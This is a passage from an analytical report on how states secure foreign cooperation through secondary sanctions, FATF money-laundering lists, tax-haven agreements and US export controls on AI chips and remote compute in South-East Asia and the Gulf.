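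A bank might comply quickly because refusing could lose it far more income than it would keep. Suppose it earns $2 million a year from payments involving Russia and $200 million from business that needs dollars. If the penalty is losing its correspondent accounts, and that would cost it the $200 million, it should drop the Russian business once it thinks the chance of a penalty is above 1 percent. A government weighing the same request also has to consider its relations with Moscow, its energy supplies and its voters. The order moved the decision from the government to the bank, which had far less reason to refuse.

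Banks in Turkey, the Emirates and China began to delay or reject payments from Russia within weeks. Turkish exports to Russia were about a third lower in the first quarter of 2024 than a year earlier. China's exports to Russia fell by about 16 percent in March, after growing rapidly for most of the two previous years. The yearly totals show a lasting decline in only one of the two countries:

| Year | Turkish exports to Russia | Chinese exports to Russia |
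|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $5.8 billion | $68 billion |
| 2022 | $9.3 billion | $76 billion |
| 2023 | $10.9 billion | $111 billion |
| 2024 | $8.6 billion | $115 billion |

Turkey's exports to Russia fell by 21 percent in 2024 while its exports to the world rose by about 2 percent, so a general slump cannot explain the decline. Even after the fall, exports to Russia were nearly 50 percent higher than before the war. Most of these exports were also ordinary goods, and a bank that can't tell a payment for clothing from a payment for electronics may refuse both. The fall is therefore a better measure of the banks' caution than of Russia's supply of weapons parts.

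Chinese exports recovered within the year because traders began paying through small regional banks with little dollar business, payment agents and companies in Hong Kong. This made imports slower and more expensive for Russia. American officials said in April 2024 that China had supplied about 90 percent of Russia's microelectronics imports in 2023. If that is right, even full cooperation from Turkey, the Emirates and Kazakhstan would have closed only the smaller routes. China's exports to Russia fell by about a tenth in 2025, but a drop in car sales accounts for much of that.

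### What asking achieved without the threat

The four episodes differ in how much the requesting side asked for and in what it could do about a refusal:

| Case | Request to outsiders | What stood behind it | What happened to trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1935 | Take note of the League's sanctions and cooperate voluntarily | Nothing, after the League dropped its plan to cut imports | American oil exports in August–December were almost eight times those of a year earlier |
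| Rhodesia, from 1966 | Apply UN sanctions | Possible damage to reputation | Swiss imports fell 26 percent by weight in 1968, while exports rose |
| Iraq, 1990 | Apply UN sanctions | Risk of isolation, but no explicit threat | Switzerland banned a small trade |
| Russia, 2023 | Stop re-exporting listed goods | Envoys' warnings and penalties on a few firms | Turkish exports of listed goods roughly tripled |
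| Russia, from December 2023 | The same | Loss of access to American banks | Turkish exports to Russia fell 21 percent in 2024, while Chinese exports fell and then recovered |

Turkey is the best comparison because the request stayed the same when the threat grew. Its exports of the listed goods were rising while the envoys relied mostly on requests, and its total exports to Russia dropped soon after the order. The comparison is imperfect because one figure covers a few dozen products and the other all trade, and because the United States had already sanctioned several Turkish companies in September 2023. Still, the timing of the drop and the banks' behaviour make the order the most likely cause.

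Requests led to Turkey's transit ban and Kazakhstan's tracking system, and gave customs officers and banks a common list to check against. Switzerland went further in 1990 without being threatened, but it gave up little trade and was already moving closer to its neighbours. American oil companies in 1935 and Turkish traders in 2023 had large profits to lose, and requests alone did not restrain them.

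### Whether a threatened request is still a request

Secondary sanctions do not legally turn a request into an order, but they do make the Russian case poor evidence that a request alone can secure cooperation. Turkey has no duty to the United States to stop the trade, its government never accepted one, and a Turkish bank that gives up its dollar business may go on serving Russian customers. But that option is of very little use to a large international bank. When a bank refuses a Russian payment to protect its accounts in New York, its refusal shows that the threat worked, but gives very little evidence of whether the bank's government found the request persuasive.

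Third countries complain that such rules are extraterritorial, meaning that one state uses them to govern conduct in another. The EU has made the same complaint against the United States. In 1996 it adopted a blocking statute that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and it extended the statute in 2018 when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran. Large European companies left Iran anyway, because they feared losing the American market more than a European penalty. The EU's measures against companies in third countries over Russia have made its objection to American sanctions harder to defend.

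The usual American answer is that every state may decide who uses its banks. That argument is strong when the penalty is only the loss of an account, but weaker when the United States freezes a foreign firm's property over a sale that involved no American person, product or payment. Controls on chips that foreign factories make with American technology raise a related problem, though they at least depend on a link to the product. The complaint is also stronger without a UN decision. Switzerland could justify joining the embargo on Iraq as support for a collective measure, whereas Turkey can reply that a group of countries is asking it to enforce their own policy. Neither objection gives a host state a right to keep selling missile parts, but both help it explain a refusal.

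Secondary sanctions also become less effective as their targets adapt. In January 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan, which it accused of helping a Russian state bank to evade sanctions. In July the EU banned transactions with two small banks in Chinese towns near the Russian border, and in August China retaliated by barring two Lithuanian banks from dealing with Chinese ones. Such penalties do little harm to a bank that does most of its business in yuan and roubles. In February 2026 the European Commission targeted goods instead, proposing to ban exports of certain machine tools and radios to Kyrgyzstan under a power the EU had created in 2023 but never used. The ban would apply to the EU's own exporters, so it would not need the Kyrgyz government's cooperation.

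## Financial standards that banks enforce against non-members

Banks refused Russian payments in early 2024 because Washington had threatened to cut them off from dollars. Banks also avoid some countries because the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has listed them, even though it cannot impose sanctions. The FATF is an intergovernmental body in Paris with about 40 members. It writes recommendations against money laundering (disguising criminal profits as honest income) and against the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The recommendations are not a treaty. Most countries are outside the FATF and had no say in them, yet nearly all have written them into law, far more than have complied with any court's invitation or any appeal to neutrals.

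### From the standard to the new law

The FATF's 40 recommendations specify which acts governments should make crimes, what records banks must keep and how they must verify customers' identities. An evaluator can compare many of the recommendations with a country's statutes line by line. Most non-member states belong to one of nine regional bodies whose members have promised to follow the same rules. Some made that promise under pressure. The political scientist Julia Morse, presenting her book *The Bankers' Blacklist* at the UCLA Burkle Center, described an early coercive process in which non-members learned that they had to comply whether or not they had helped to write the standards.

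Roughly every ten years, a team of experts visits each country and grades its laws and how well they work. A country with too many failing grades is considered for listing, and if it does not improve enough in the time allowed, the FATF names it publicly. Most such countries go on the "grey list", which is for governments that have agreed to an action plan with deadlines. The worst cases go on the "black list", and for these the FATF calls on other governments to make their banks apply extra checks or, at the extreme, to take countermeasures such as barring the country's banks from opening branches.

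Banks take notice because their own regulators punish them for having the wrong customers. Morse (2019), in *International Financial Regulation and Disruptions to International Trade*, notes that the United States fined HSBC $1.9 billion in 2012. Banks must look harder at risky customers, but the rules leave it unclear who those are. A public list from a body of governments gives banks a convenient way to identify them, and a compliance department can put it straight into its risk model.

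Some governments legally require banks to act on the black list. British regulations require banks to make enhanced checks on any customer established in a black-listed country, and HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) tells firms to consult the FATF's own list. The FATF can therefore change what British banks have to do without a vote in Parliament. The grey list has less legal force. According to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), the FATF does not ask for enhanced checks on every customer from a grey-listed country. Since 30 June 2026, British law has not automatically required them either.

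A grey-listed country can still expect slower and more expensive payments. Some foreign banks close the correspondent accounts they hold for the country's banks, because these accounts bring in little business and could expose them to a large fine. Exporters may then struggle to get letters of credit, in which a bank guarantees that they will be paid. In a 2015 World Bank survey that Morse cites, 75 percent of large global banks said they had withdrawn from some correspondent relationships, although other new banking rules also contributed.

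Local banks feel these costs early. They complain to ministers who may never have heard of the FATF, and end up lobbying for stricter regulation of their own industry. In the Philippines, remittance companies also pressed for a new law. Once a government passes such a law and completes the rest of its plan, the FATF sends a team to check and takes the country off the list.

Côte d'Ivoire spent two years on the FATF grey list. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that the FATF listed the country on 25 October 2024 and agreed an action plan with it on supervision, investigations and information sharing. In June 2026 the FATF judged the plan substantially complete. It sent a team to verify the reforms and removed the country from the list on 30 October.

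### The first blacklist

In its first decade the FATF relied mainly on reviews among its own members. It then examined 47 outside jurisdictions over two years and put 23 of them on a list of Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories:

| Year | Added | Removed | On the list at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 2001 | 8 | 4 | 19 |
| 2002 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| 2003 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
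| 2004 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 2005 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2006 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

More than half of the jurisdictions on the FATF's non-cooperative list had left it by the end of 2002. The Bahamas and the Cayman Islands, which depended largely on foreign finance, left after only a year. Russia left in October 2002 and joined the FATF in 2003. Nigeria and Myanmar took the longest, and Western sanctions had already isolated Myanmar. The FATF called for countermeasures against only Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar. Ukraine changed its law, and the FATF withdrew its call against the country within about two months.

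Every country eventually got off the list, but this overstates the list's success, because governments got off largely by passing laws and the FATF has since listed several of them again. The list also caused resentment, because every country on it was a non-member. Financial Regulation International's *New FATF twists on AML jurisdiction risk* describes the procedure as "fraught with political difficulty". The FATF started its current lists in February 2010, after G20 leaders called for it to step up its work (FinCEN 2010). This time it also listed some of its own members, including Greece and Turkey.

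### Laws against financing terrorism

Morse's main test concerns laws that make it a crime to fund terrorists. Al Qaeda spent between $300,000 and $500,000 on the attacks of 11 September 2001, and most of the money moved through ordinary bank transfers that nobody flagged. Fewer than ten countries had such laws at the time. Later that month, the Security Council's binding Resolution 1373 required all states to criminalise terrorist financing, but many governments passed laws with large gaps. By Morse's count, about 20 countries had strong laws in 2009 and more than 100 had them in 2015. The resolution had therefore achieved little in eight years, and the increase came only after the FATF began its new lists.

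She then compared listed and unlisted countries. In 2009, none of the countries that the FATF later listed had a strong law, compared with about 20 percent of those it never listed. Within 60 months of being listed, almost all of the listed countries had one. An unlisted country had only around a 25 percent chance of adopting one over the same length of time. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, were slower than many poorer countries that it did list.

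Morse also estimates that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law. That is twice the ratio of 100 percent to 25 percent, presumably because Morse compared how quickly the two groups were adopting laws at any given moment.

This is strong evidence that listing led governments to pass laws. The FATF chose the countries with the weakest systems rather than a random selection, which should have made quick reform harder. The comparison is less informative about why governments passed the laws. The FATF's *Improving Global AML/CFT Compliance* (2010), one of the first grey lists, included "adequately criminalising money laundering and terrorist financing" in Angola's plan. Angola could not leave the list without that law, while unlisted countries faced no such condition. The gap between the two groups therefore reflects the combined effect of public naming, a written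 plan, repeated checks and any pressure from banks.

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argues that listed states complied mostly because international banks moved resources away from them, which made continued non-compliance expensive. She finds that countries complied fastest where cross-border banking mattered most. However, the FATF also threatened to suspend Turkey's membership, which it cannot do to a non-member.

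### Whether banks punish listed countries

Morse's estimate implies that listing cut lending between foreign and local banks by about 14 percent. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned this explanation and reran her model. It had included only ten of the 47 listed countries because data on inflation, debt and other controls were missing for the rest. When they dropped the controls and included all the countries, the fall shrank to between 2 and 3 percent, which is too small to distinguish from chance. They also found no reliable effect on foreign direct investment, portfolio investment or World Bank aid.

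They also interviewed people who help banks to screen customers. Banks work with dozens of lists, which often contradict each other, and buy detailed profiles of individual clients from specialist companies. A list of countries is crude by comparison. A standard questionnaire from a group of large global banks has 107 questions for other banks. Nine of these refer to the FATF, but none is about its lists.

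These results weaken the case for a large average penalty without ruling one out. Under the newest method, plausible effects on quarterly bank lending range from a fall of about 35 percent to a rise of about 26 percent. An average can also hide severe harm to a few small countries. Morse describes periods when no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru.

Other estimates vary widely. Morse's draft on trade associates listing with a fall in exports, given as 40.9 percent in the abstract and 53 percent in the text, but only in countries where foreign buyers and sellers find contracts risky. Either figure would be very large, given how little banks are formally asked to do. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) finds negative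 correlations mainly from 2008 to 2015 and some positive ones later, perhaps because from 2016 the FATF listed only countries that had committed to a plan. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money*, studied the FATF's evaluations rather than its lists. They found that trade between countries fell by 4 percent on average and foreign direct investment rose by 8 percent, so tighter rules may reassure investors even as they slow payments.

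Governments may comply even if listing does them little harm, because officials in many countries believed it would hurt. One told the political scientist J. C. Sharman that the prospect was like "a gun to the head". Case-Ruchala and Nance think this belief explains most of the compliance. If they are right, the method takes little effort but could lose its effect on a government that spends years on the list without noticing much harm. Vietnam has missed the deadlines in its action plan, perhaps because it has stopped worrying about the list, though a slow bureaucracy would also explain the delay.

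### Laws that nobody applies

Sharman has argued since the 2000s that many poorer countries adopted these laws under pressure, or to look respectable to investors, rather than to solve a problem at home. A government that passes a law for those reasons has little reason to spend money on enforcing it.

His work with Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson suggests that private firms treat the rules in much the same way. The three researchers posed as customers who wanted to remain anonymous and sent thousands of emails to firms that set up companies. Mentioning the FATF and its rules in the email made no significant difference to how many firms followed the rules. Firms in rich countries followed them less often than firms in tax havens.

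There is a similar gap between states' official grades and what their banks do. *Estimating Money Launderings Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96 percent of states are compliant or largely compliant with the recommendation to criminalise money laundering, yet banks often fail to screen their customers as the law requires. The American Bar Foundation's *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014) found that the FATF's earlier assessments had dealt almost entirely with formal compliance. The FATF had also never demonstrated that following its standards reduces laundering.

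The FATF now grades effectiveness separately from the law, and the results are poor. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* quotes FATF president Giles Thomson as saying in October 2026 that 84 percent of assessed outcomes in the least developed countries had low effectiveness. The FATF asked Angola for a criminal law in 2010 and put the country back on the grey list in October 2024. Iraq returned to the list in June 2026, eight years after leaving it. According to Shafaq News' *Global financial watchdog returns Iraq to financial crime list*, Iraq's new plan requires more investigations and prosecutions, and effective penalties for firms that break the rules.

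On the four grades of outcome, a law that nobody applies counts as little more than an assurance. The mechanism is good at producing laws because evaluators can check a statute quickly from Paris. Enforcement is harder to check because it depends on police, prosecutors and bank clerks, whom foreign evaluators see for only a week or two every ten years. Some governments also lack trained staff, and a small country with little financial crime may reasonably prefer to spend its money elsewhere. The FATF partly conceded this in October 2026, when it agreed to tailor its assessments of low-capacity countries.

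Some evidence suggests that the laws reduce terrorism. Morse finds that countries with strong laws on terrorist financing later have fewer and less deadly attacks. She cautions that this is only a correlation, because a government worried enough to pass such a law is probably taking other precautions too.

### Iran, North Korea and the lists of late 2026

After the FATF's October 2026 meeting, the black list contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks for countermeasures against the first two and enhanced checks on Myanmar, where criminal gangs run large online fraud operations. It has warned that it will consider countermeasures against Myanmar too unless it sees progress by February 2027.

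FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 places in June. In October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none. The remaining 18 are Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen.

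Iran agreed to an action plan in 2016 and has still not completed most of it. HeadTopics' *FATF Perbarui Daftar Yurisdiksi Berisiko Tinggi Tanpa Perubahan* (2026) reports that Iran has informed the FATF that it has ratified the UN conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing, but that the FATF considers the reservations Iran attached too broad. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) adds that Iran has yet to criminalise terrorist financing to the FATF's standard.

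The obvious explanation is that being on the list does Iran little additional harm, since American secondary sanctions already keep most international banks out of the country and would continue to do so if the FATF removed it. Full compliance would also make it harder for the government to fund armed groups abroad, such as Hezbollah in Lebanon, which other states consider terrorists. Iran's partial steps suggest that some officials still see a benefit in leaving the list, perhaps easier payments with China and other countries that do not follow American sanctions.

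North Korea has no private banks to lobby for reform and almost no lawful foreign banking to lose. It also earns money from cybertheft and moves it through shell companies and cryptocurrency, activities the standards are meant to stop. Complying would mean giving up this income in return for banking access that UN sanctions would still restrict.

### Tax havens and the money that moved

Lists worked less well when private actors wanted to avoid the standard. In 2000 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, listed 35 tax havens, and within two years all but seven had promised to cooperate, but banking secrecy continued. In April 2009 the G20 threatened sanctions, and the OECD began sorting countries by whether they had signed at least 12 agreements to share tax information on request. The four countries in the bottom group, Costa Rica, Malaysia, the Philippines and Uruguay, made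 commitments and moved up within a week. By the end of the year tax havens had signed more than 300 agreements, but some were with each other or with places such as Greenland, whose residents had little money to hide.

In *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014), the economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman found that when a haven signed an agreement with a country, deposits in that haven by the country's residents fell by about 11 percent. Most of the money moved to havens that had no agreement with the owners' country instead of returning home, so the total held offshore barely changed and the least cooperative havens gained business.

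Banks avoid listed countries to protect themselves from fines, but tax evaders want the secrecy that the standard forbids, so havens that refused to adopt it gained business. Governments later reduced this problem by having more than 100 jurisdictions exchange account information automatically, which left evaders with fewer places to move their accounts.

### What the mechanism needs

Outsiders have to be able to see whether a country has met the standard. They can easily check a statute, but nobody in London could tell whether Franco's police were really looking for a German agent. The OECD's count of 12 agreements shows that an observable standard can still measure the wrong thing.

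Private firms must also have their own reason to act on the list. The FATF could rely on fines from American and European regulators to give banks that reason, so its requests always involved some coercion. If regulators stopped fining banks, or banks came to trust their own client files more than the lists, the pressure on governments would weaken.

Finally, the host has to need those firms, as the Bahamas did and North Korea does not. A country can also be too important for the FATF's members to agree to list it. They suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but have not listed it. Crowell & Moring's *EU Amendments To List Of High-Risk AML/CTF Countries* (2026) reports that the EU added Russia to its own list of high-risk countries in January 2026. European banks must therefore make extra checks on Russian customers that the FATF has not asked banks elsewhere to make.

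## AI chips and data centres held abroad

The FATF's lists influence governments whose economies need foreign banks. Countries that want frontier compute depend on foreign suppliers in a similar way. Nvidia, an American company, designs most advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make them using machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. A government that wants to control chips abroad therefore has only a few firms to press. A bank can close an account at any time, but Nvidia cannot recall a chip already running in Malaysia, so pressing these firms works best before delivery.

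### Where the chips are

Most frontier compute is in the United States and belongs to American companies, and China has the next largest share. Other countries' shares are harder to determine because a chip's buyer, location and user may be in different places. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's global chip revenue but uses 1 percent of the chips, according to 2025 figures in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries.

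Malaysia has many more of the actual machines. Its data centres have 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, and people in the industry estimate that about half of it serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The country's second finance minister says the largest cloud companies there are mostly Western and use the capacity mainly for themselves. Both descriptions could be roughly right, but Malaysia has never required data centres to disclose their customers.

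Chinese companies rent computing power abroad because American law stops them from buying the best chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asia by late 2025, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). They usually leased the capacity from non-Chinese owners. DeepSeek was an exception and trained its models in China, on Nvidia chips it had bought before the American bans.

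A host state could receive at least five different requests about chips on its territory:

| Request | What the host state needs to carry it out | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report who owns and uses the chips | A disclosure law | Malaysia is preparing one |
| Inspect a data centre | A right of entry and people who understand the equipment | Singapore offers to help American officials do it |
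| Cut off a user | The customer's identity and legal grounds | Malaysia has promised to tell operators not to serve blacklisted firms |
| Stop a training run | A way to tell training from other work, or control of the power supply | Untested in the cases below |
| Refuse re-export | Customs checks and a record of who imported what | Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 |

Officials can do most of this through paperwork or border checks. Stopping a training run is much harder because the host country has to act within weeks, against a paying customer, on evidence that probably comes from a foreign intelligence service.

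### Chip-making machines from the Netherlands and Japan

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The controls would have achieved much less if Chinese factories could have bought the equipment elsewhere. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron are strong in equipment for other steps of chipmaking. The United States asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar controls, and the three reached an understanding in January 2023 without publishing a text. Japan's controls took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September.

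Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that the United States then added more equipment to its own list that October, apparently to match the Japanese and Dutch restrictions. The United States also claimed authority over some older ASML machines because they contained American parts. In 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of two of these models, so ASML no longer had to apply to Washington for them.

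Compared with the earlier cases, this request was a great success, since two governments with no duty to act changed their laws within a year. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Both countries rely on the United States for their defence, and each already had an export licensing office that dealt with a few large companies. Washington could also have blocked many of the sales itself because the machines contained American parts. The Dutch had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, so the request made less difference than one might infer from the new laws. Chinese factories also had months to stock up between the agreement and the controls, much as Germany hurried to buy Spanish wolfram in January 1944.

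### Licences for the Gulf states

The United States imposed a licence requirement on exports of restricted chips to the Gulf states before bargaining with them. American officials had seen Chinese companies obtain these chips through third countries. In October 2023 they extended the requirement to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and other countries (Mondaq, *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023).

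Washington could then offer each licence in return for concessions. G42, the leading AI company in Abu Dhabi, removed Huawei equipment from its systems and sold its Chinese investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in it. In May 2025 the Emirates promised strong protections against diversion as part of an agreement on a large AI campus. These concessions are easier to explain than most in this history because the Emirates wanted the chips badly, had money to pay for them and could not get equally good ones from China.

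The United States briefly had a published rule on what states would get in return for such cooperation. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) summarises this AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have given larger chip allocations to states that made security commitments. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Officials now decide each licence case by case, so a host has to guess what it will get for cooperating, and an uncertain reward counts for less in the earlier inequality.

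### Singapore, Malaysia and the missing information

Singapore began investigating chip shipments without an American request. After an anonymous tip-off, police raided 22 locations in February 2025 and charged three men with fraud over servers that probably contained restricted Nvidia chips. The servers had gone to Malaysia, and Singapore could not tell whether they had stayed there. According to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*, the law minister, K. Shanmugam, asked Malaysia and the United States for information.

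The wider investigation also covered Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore. On 24 June 2025 officials from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, inspected the company's shipments. Singapore says it first learned of Washington's interest in the firm that day. Its police questioned Megaspeed's chief executive the same day and impounded her passport. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports that the police returned her passport in February 2026, having found too little evidence that she had made false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for giving them inaccurate information, and she left the country the day she got her passport back.

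The American government did not help Singapore much either. Singapore was also investigating Super Micro, an American server maker, and repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI to help secure the company's cooperation. iTnews' *Singapore says US offered limited help in its probe* quotes the home affairs ministry as saying it had received "limited information or assistance". The Justice Department may have had good reasons, since it was prosecuting three people associated with Super Micro and had a case to protect, but a host country cannot prosecute if it cannot get the evidence.

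Prime Minister Lawrence Wong set out Singapore's position on 24 November 2026, a day after Washington moved to blacklist Megaspeed and six related companies. "We do not enforce America's export controls," he said, but Singapore did not want companies to use the country to get around them. It was working on a mechanism through which the United States could "do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. This would let Singapore cooperate without adopting another country's law. Because American inspectors would do the work, it would also avoid much of the trouble the Allies had with Franco's police. But the host must trust the foreign inspectors, and few governments would let them into data centres that hold their own citizens' records.

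Malaysia's response has been less consistent. It began requiring permits to export American AI chips in July 2025, after pressure from Washington. In November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. He said he could not see which law would apply if the firm had bought chips for its own data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). His ministry said the next day that it had not cleared the company. Johari also said that some tenants of Malaysian data centres had imported and re-exported chips, but later that month he told Malaysiakini that he had seen no documents proving it (*Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*).

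Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia had received no formal request from the United States or Singapore about the chips but would "of course" collaborate. Singapore's minister had said publicly in March 2025 that his government had asked Malaysia for information. The two statements may refer to different shipments or different kinds of request. A formal written request with evidence attached would at least have made it harder for Malaysia to delay acting.

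By late November Malaysia's second finance minister had promised, "We will comply." The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* cites an estimate by the Malaysian bank CIMB that the new American controls could lower the country's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case. The economy was growing at over 5 percent, so Malaysia could afford to cooperate, although the cost would fall heavily on its booming data centre and cloud industry, which accounted for more than a third of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026.

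Malaysia may not know enough to carry out its promise. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Johari asked the United States for a list of buyers on 1 December, telling Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." Spain after 1945 was the opposite case, because the Allies supplied detailed lists of names and the Spanish police did not act on them. Malaysia may be asking for the list in order to delay, but Washington can find out by sending it.

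Disclosure laws will be slow to help. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that Malaysia's government expects to introduce a data centre bill in 2027. Most operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their customers, and a company that rents out only the building and the power may not know who uses the machines. Electricity records are a poor substitute for disclosure. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites the view that it is "virtually impossible" to count a site's AI chips from its power use alone. A cluster of 750 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, draws roughly one megawatt, less than a thousandth of Malaysia's data centre capacity.

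### The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026

Until that month, American controls dealt mainly with where chips went, and renting out chips in a third country to Chinese companies seemed legal. The new BIS rule also covers how chips are used. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another restricted country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 is rated at 15,840, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s.

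The rule counts data centres that share work as one, so a company cannot avoid it just by splitting one large training run between several sites. The company could still rent smaller clusters for unconnected tasks. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, if the exporter files a notice.

Chips that are already abroad can also need a licence. If a data centre starts renting them to a restricted company above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer inside the host country. Operators that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them. For new sales, the exporter must ask about the data centre's customers and cannot ignore a refusal to answer. These checks are much like those banks make on clients from FATF-listed countries.

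The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are used for. Exports to about 40 other countries already needed licences, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). American-owned recipients in the five countries are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. None of the five governments has a legal duty to help, but BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists import restrictions and blacklisting among the possible responses.

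Like the 2023 order on foreign banks, the rule shifts much of the decision from governments to companies. But a data centre operator may have far more to lose by complying than a bank did. In the earlier example, a 1 percent chance of punishment was enough for a bank to drop its Russian business. Suppose instead that Chinese customers provide 49 percent of an operator's income and the penalty would close the whole business. The operator is then better off keeping those customers unless it thinks the chance of the penalty is above 49 percent.

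Nvidia has told its cloud partners to keep Chinese customers' share below 49 percent. It probably chose that limit to stay under the threshold in an earlier American rule. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that rule applied when a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Lenders may be more cautious than the operators. A Malaysian banker told The Straits Times that no lender would finance a company once the United States began to investigate it.

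BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. It previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers that Congress has not passed. BIS now maintains that renting such power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which surprised much of the industry. Its best argument is that it still regulates the chips, because an exporter may attach conditions to how a buyer uses them. That argument works well for new sales, but less well for a Malaysian company that installed its chips in 2024 and relied on the earlier advice.

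### Moonshot and the search for other hosts

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is especially exposed because it rents its computing power for training and prefers foreign suppliers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The company expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4, its next model, might then arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot has also dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre.

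The dropped deal is the firmest evidence of an effect so far. The forecast of a longer interval comes from one unnamed person and assumes a complete loss of access, but BIS may still grant licences. OpenAI and Anthropic were also slowing Chinese companies by getting better at blocking distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. Z.ai, a rival of Moonshot, had already fallen behind schedule partly for that reason, so it would be wrong to blame the whole delay on the rule.

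According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot held talks about using European clusters of 8,000 or more chips, mainly to run models. Even if the chips were no better than H100s, a cluster of that size would be more than ten times the American threshold, which also applies in Europe. A company that needs thousands of Nvidia chips has fewer places to go than tax evaders, who could move their money to a haven that had signed no agreement.

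Its other option is Chinese hardware. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant, who says that China still struggles to make enough chips for training, and that it will become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the change could make Chinese companies less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. That possibility is the main strategic objection to the rule. However, China was already trying to replace Nvidia, and had blocked imports of a chip that Washington was willing to sell. The rule may speed up that effort, but China would probably continue it even if the rule were withdrawn.

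Malaysian critics worry about their own country's choice. One business adviser warned that a total ban on chip exports would push trusted partners into "Beijing's embrace". That fear is reasonable for the 2030s, but for now China can hardly offer Malaysia many advanced chips when its own developers don't have enough.

### Who stayed outside the Paris Call

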